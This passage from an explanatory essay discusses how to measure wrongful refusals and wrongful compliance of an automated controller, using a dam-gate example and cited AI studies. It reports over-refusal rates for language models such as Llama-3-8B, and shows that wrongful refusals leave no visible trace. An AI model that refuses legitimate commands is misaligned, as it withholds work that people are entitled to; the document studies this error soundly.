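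*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 variants of each underlying rule. The correlation between variants of the same rule averaged 0.90, so the whole benchmark provided only as much information as about 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error for a model with 75% accuracy from ±1.2 percentage points to ±7.5.

The six CATWAY configurations all judged the same 142 instructions, so their 852 judgments are not independent tests. Similarly, a security expert who tries 100 forged commands, adapting each one to the previous response, has run only one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial would need a different expert to start from scratch.

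Reusing the same commands does help when comparing two controllers. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent reliability, replays the same faults for each system under test. Suppose two gate controllers face the same 500 harmful commands. Both execute four of them, the first alone executes another eight, and the second alone executes one. If the controllers were equally good, each of the nine disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur only about 4% of the time. Totals of 12 and five from two separate sets of commands would be weaker evidence of a difference.

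### What nobody sees after a refusal

The correct response is known for test commands but not for commands in service. People downstream notice the water when the controller wrongly opens the gates, but when it wrongly refuses to open them, usually nothing happens and nobody learns what opening them would have done.

Suppose the controller wrongly refuses 12 orders for a full opening in a year, all early in the night. Each refusal has a 1 in 120 chance of leading to a breach, so the owner has a 90% chance of seeing no breach that year. The owner could easily conclude that the refusals did no harm, or that they were all correct.

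The missing outcomes distort later decisions as well. An owner who sees only wrongful compliances has a reason to lower the threshold after each one but never sees evidence for raising it. Data from executed commands also understate how common harmful commands are. If 1% of 10,000 commands are harmful and the controller refuses 65% of those and 8.75% of the rest, only about 0.4% of the commands it executes are harmful. An engineer who used that figure as the base rate would underestimate it by a factor of more than two.

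One solution is to make occasional exceptions at random. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) concerns AI systems whose answers are either released directly or sent to a person first. Experts have to judge the answers that a rule would release in order to estimate its error rate, so the pilot assigns thresholds to tasks at random. A dam's owner could similarly execute a random tenth of the commands just above the threshold and count each outcome ten times. At p = 0.22 and t = 0.20, the expected loss from each exception is only 4 higher than from refusing. That might be acceptable for small gate movements, but hardly for a release of water that could drown someone.

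### Recovering the missing outcomes

**Shadow operation** avoids the problem because the controller makes decisions but doesn't act on them. Operators run the dam as before, and the controller records which commands it would have refused. The operators carry out those commands anyway, so the owner can see the results. The tests of a ground-collision system on recorded Cessna flights used a similar method.

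Shadow operation is slow to collect harmful commands, though. If a dam receives 200 commands a year and 1% are harmful, collecting 300 harmful ones takes 150 years, and the controller doesn't protect the dam in the meantime. Shadow operation gives a good estimate of wrongful refusals on routine days much sooner. But it cannot show whether operators would disable the controller or forgers would adapt to it, since neither group experiences its refusals.

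**Simulation** can estimate what would have happened if the controller had not refused. The owner knows afterwards how much water reached the reservoir, so engineers can replay the night in a computer model with the gates open. They can also simulate as many rare floods and forged commands as they need. The main weakness is that the simulation may share the controller's mistakes. If both use the same wrong map of the valley, the simulation will make refusals caused by the map's errors look correct.

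**Expert review** works on real refusals, and a random sample of them is enough to estimate both rates. Suppose the controller refused 120 of 10,000 commands. Reviewers examine 30 of the 120 and judge 12 to have been wrong, so about 48 of all the refusals were wrong and 72 were right. Damage records show that 30 of the 9,880 executed commands were harmful. Then

wrongful-refusal rate = 48 / (48 + 9,850) ≈ 0.5%

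wrongful-compliance rate = 30 / (30 + 72) ≈ 29%

Neither rate can be calculated without the review, because both denominators include refused commands. The sample is small, so the true share of wrong refusals could be from about 23% to 59%. Reviewers who know that no flood came may judge a refusal more kindly than the evidence at the time justified. They need the later river data to decide whether the command was harmful, but they should decide this before learning what the controller did.

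Incident reports are useful for discovering new kinds of error but poor for estimating rates, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. Drug regulators have the same difficulty. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using voluntary reports from doctors and patients to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

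A lack of reports means little unless most people would have reported a problem. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where no burglaries are reported. This is fairly good evidence that there were none if 99% of residents answered the question, and weak evidence if 10% did. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. A dam's owner can ask the same about complaints of wrongful refusal, especially if operators have to fill in a long form to complain.

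**Staged drills** test for both errors using orders whose correct response is known. The owner sends genuine emergency orders and imitation forgeries while the gates are disconnected or only allowed to move slightly. But after 50 successful emergency drills, the wrongful-refusal rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Drills also tend to take place in good weather, with working telephones and staff who expect something to happen.

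A clean result is more informative if the drill would have exposed a bad controller. Kaur recommends checking this with a positive control, a system known to have the fault. Suppose a team of imitation forgers succeeds against 90% of unsafe controllers and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new controller, the odds that the controller is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable controllers and still 90% of unsafe ones, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. How informative the drill is therefore depends on both success rates.

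### When labellers disagree

All these methods need someone to decide which commands were harmful, and careful people often disagree. In *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026), three reviewers marked whether accounts of aviation incidents contained a hazard. Their agreement before discussion had a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people chose whether to allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 items, and agreed on 85.5% of them.

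Language models used as judges are more consistent, but they can repeat the same errors. In *Before You Continue* (2026), a study of safety awareness in conversational assistants, automated judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.93, while a person agreed with the recorded labels at only 0.53. Asking the same judge again adds little information, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings from one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

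Refusals seem easier for judges to recognise than harmful compliance. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two automated judges agreed with human labels at kappas of 0.92 and 0.95 for refusals, but 0.78 and 0.76 for unsafe compliance. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the two judges' results had a correlation of 0.99 on over-refusal but only 0.36 on harmful compliance. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% according to one judge and 1.12% according to the other.

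The audit's human check does not settle which judge was right. In 50 cases where the judges disagreed, one researcher reportedly agreed with the first judge 47 times and the second 41 times. The two figures cannot both be correct, because the researcher could agree with only one judge in each case.

Even a few wrong labels can swamp a low error rate. Suppose a controller executes 1% of harmful commands and 95% of legitimate ones, and 3% of the commands labelled harmful are really legitimate. Its measured wrongful-compliance rate is

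0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 95% ≈ 3.8%

A controller that never executed a harmful command would still score at least 2.9%. The engineers should therefore have a second person check each apparent failure. They should also check a sample of apparent successes, because correcting only the labels that count against the controller would make it look better than it is.

Reviewers may disagree about facts, such as whether the river would have overtopped the dam, and better data can resolve this. They may also disagree about values, such as whether a small risk of a breach justified flooding a road. That is a disagreement about the costs of each error, which more data won't resolve. The owner can calculate the error rates under each reviewer's labels and see whether the choice of controller changes. Suppose reviewers agree that 60 of 100 refusals were right and 25 were wrong, and dispute the other 15. Then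 between 25% and 40% were wrong. Neither figure is a reason for alarm at t = 0.2, where even a well-set controller could be wrong in almost 80% of its refusals.

### Tests unlike real emergencies

Correct labels and a large sample do not help if the tests leave out important cases. Kaur explains that finding no failures in one set of cases puts no limit on failures in another unless some assumption connects the two, because all the failures could occur in situations the test rarely includes. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) also warns that statistical bounds on the risk from AI agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

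The choice of test set can change which of two models refuses more harmless prompts. In one audit, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and Teuken-7B refused 4.6%. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused 4.2% and Teuken-7B refused 11.1%.

Whether tests understate or overstate the error rates depends on how they differ from real conditions. Drills in good weather with crude forgeries make both rates look too low, while a collection of deliberately confusing commands makes both look too high for ordinary use.

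Suppose a gate controller wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate commands in calm weather but 30% in severe floods, when some gauges have failed. If 5% of legitimate commands come in severe floods, its overall wrongful refusal rate is 3.4%, which doesn't look much worse than 2%. But with C_R at 40 in calm weather and 480 in a flood, those 5% of commands cause about 90% of the loss from wrongful refusals. A test run only in calm weather would miss that 90%.

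If the tests have the wrong mix of weather conditions, engineers can correct for it by measuring both error rates separately for each condition and weighting them by how often that condition occurs. This only works for conditions they have tested, so replaying past floods with some gauges switched off is likely to be more useful than testing another thousand commands in calm weather.

### When to recalibrate and when to move the threshold

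After the controller enters service, a high error rate can tempt the owner to adjust the threshold, whatever caused the errors. But the threshold depends only on the costs, so most new data should change something else:

| What has changed | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | New houses downstream, or a gatekeeper at the dam | The threshold |
| Share of harmful commands, with the evidence otherwise unchanged | More forgeries of the same kind | The base rate used to calculate p |
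| Frequency of harm at a given score | A new credentials system | The calibration of the scores |
| How well the scores separate the two kinds of command | Forgers learn to imitate the evidence the controller relies on | The evidence or the scoring model |

If reviewers examine 40 refused commands that all scored 0.50, about 20 should prove harmful. If only eight do, the scores almost certainly need recalibrating, because a calibrated controller would produce a count that low less than once in 1,000 times. If 17 do, there is no good reason to change anything. The owner should also allow for repeated checks, because a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

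Replacing a component is a reason to recalibrate without waiting for errors. Chang and colleagues calibrate their refusal scores and set the thresholds separately for each chat model, because models differ in how they represent and refuse requests.

Automatic updates without labelled outcomes are risky. When Derner let CATWAY re-estimate the share of each kind of instruction from the model's own unlabelled answers, average loss rose from 0.052 to 0.213 on the new robots and from 0.120 to 0.303 on the smart-home benchmark. He proposes instead tracking how often operators confirm an instruction unchanged after the robot asks about it. A rise would suggest that the robot was asking too often, but he has not tested this monitor in service.

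A single accident is weak evidence that the threshold is wrong. If a dam receives 200 commands a year, 1% are harmful and the controller executes 35% of those, the owner should expect about seven wrongful compliances in ten years even if the threshold is right. An accident can still show that a cost estimate was wrong. If a needless release early in the night causes damage of 400 instead of 160 because people have built houses on the floodplain, future releases will probably cost more too. With C_R still at 40, the threshold should fall from 0.2 to 40/440, or about 0.09. If the damage was higher only because of a festival on the riverbank that night, the average C_E has hardly changed, and the threshold should stay close to 0.2.
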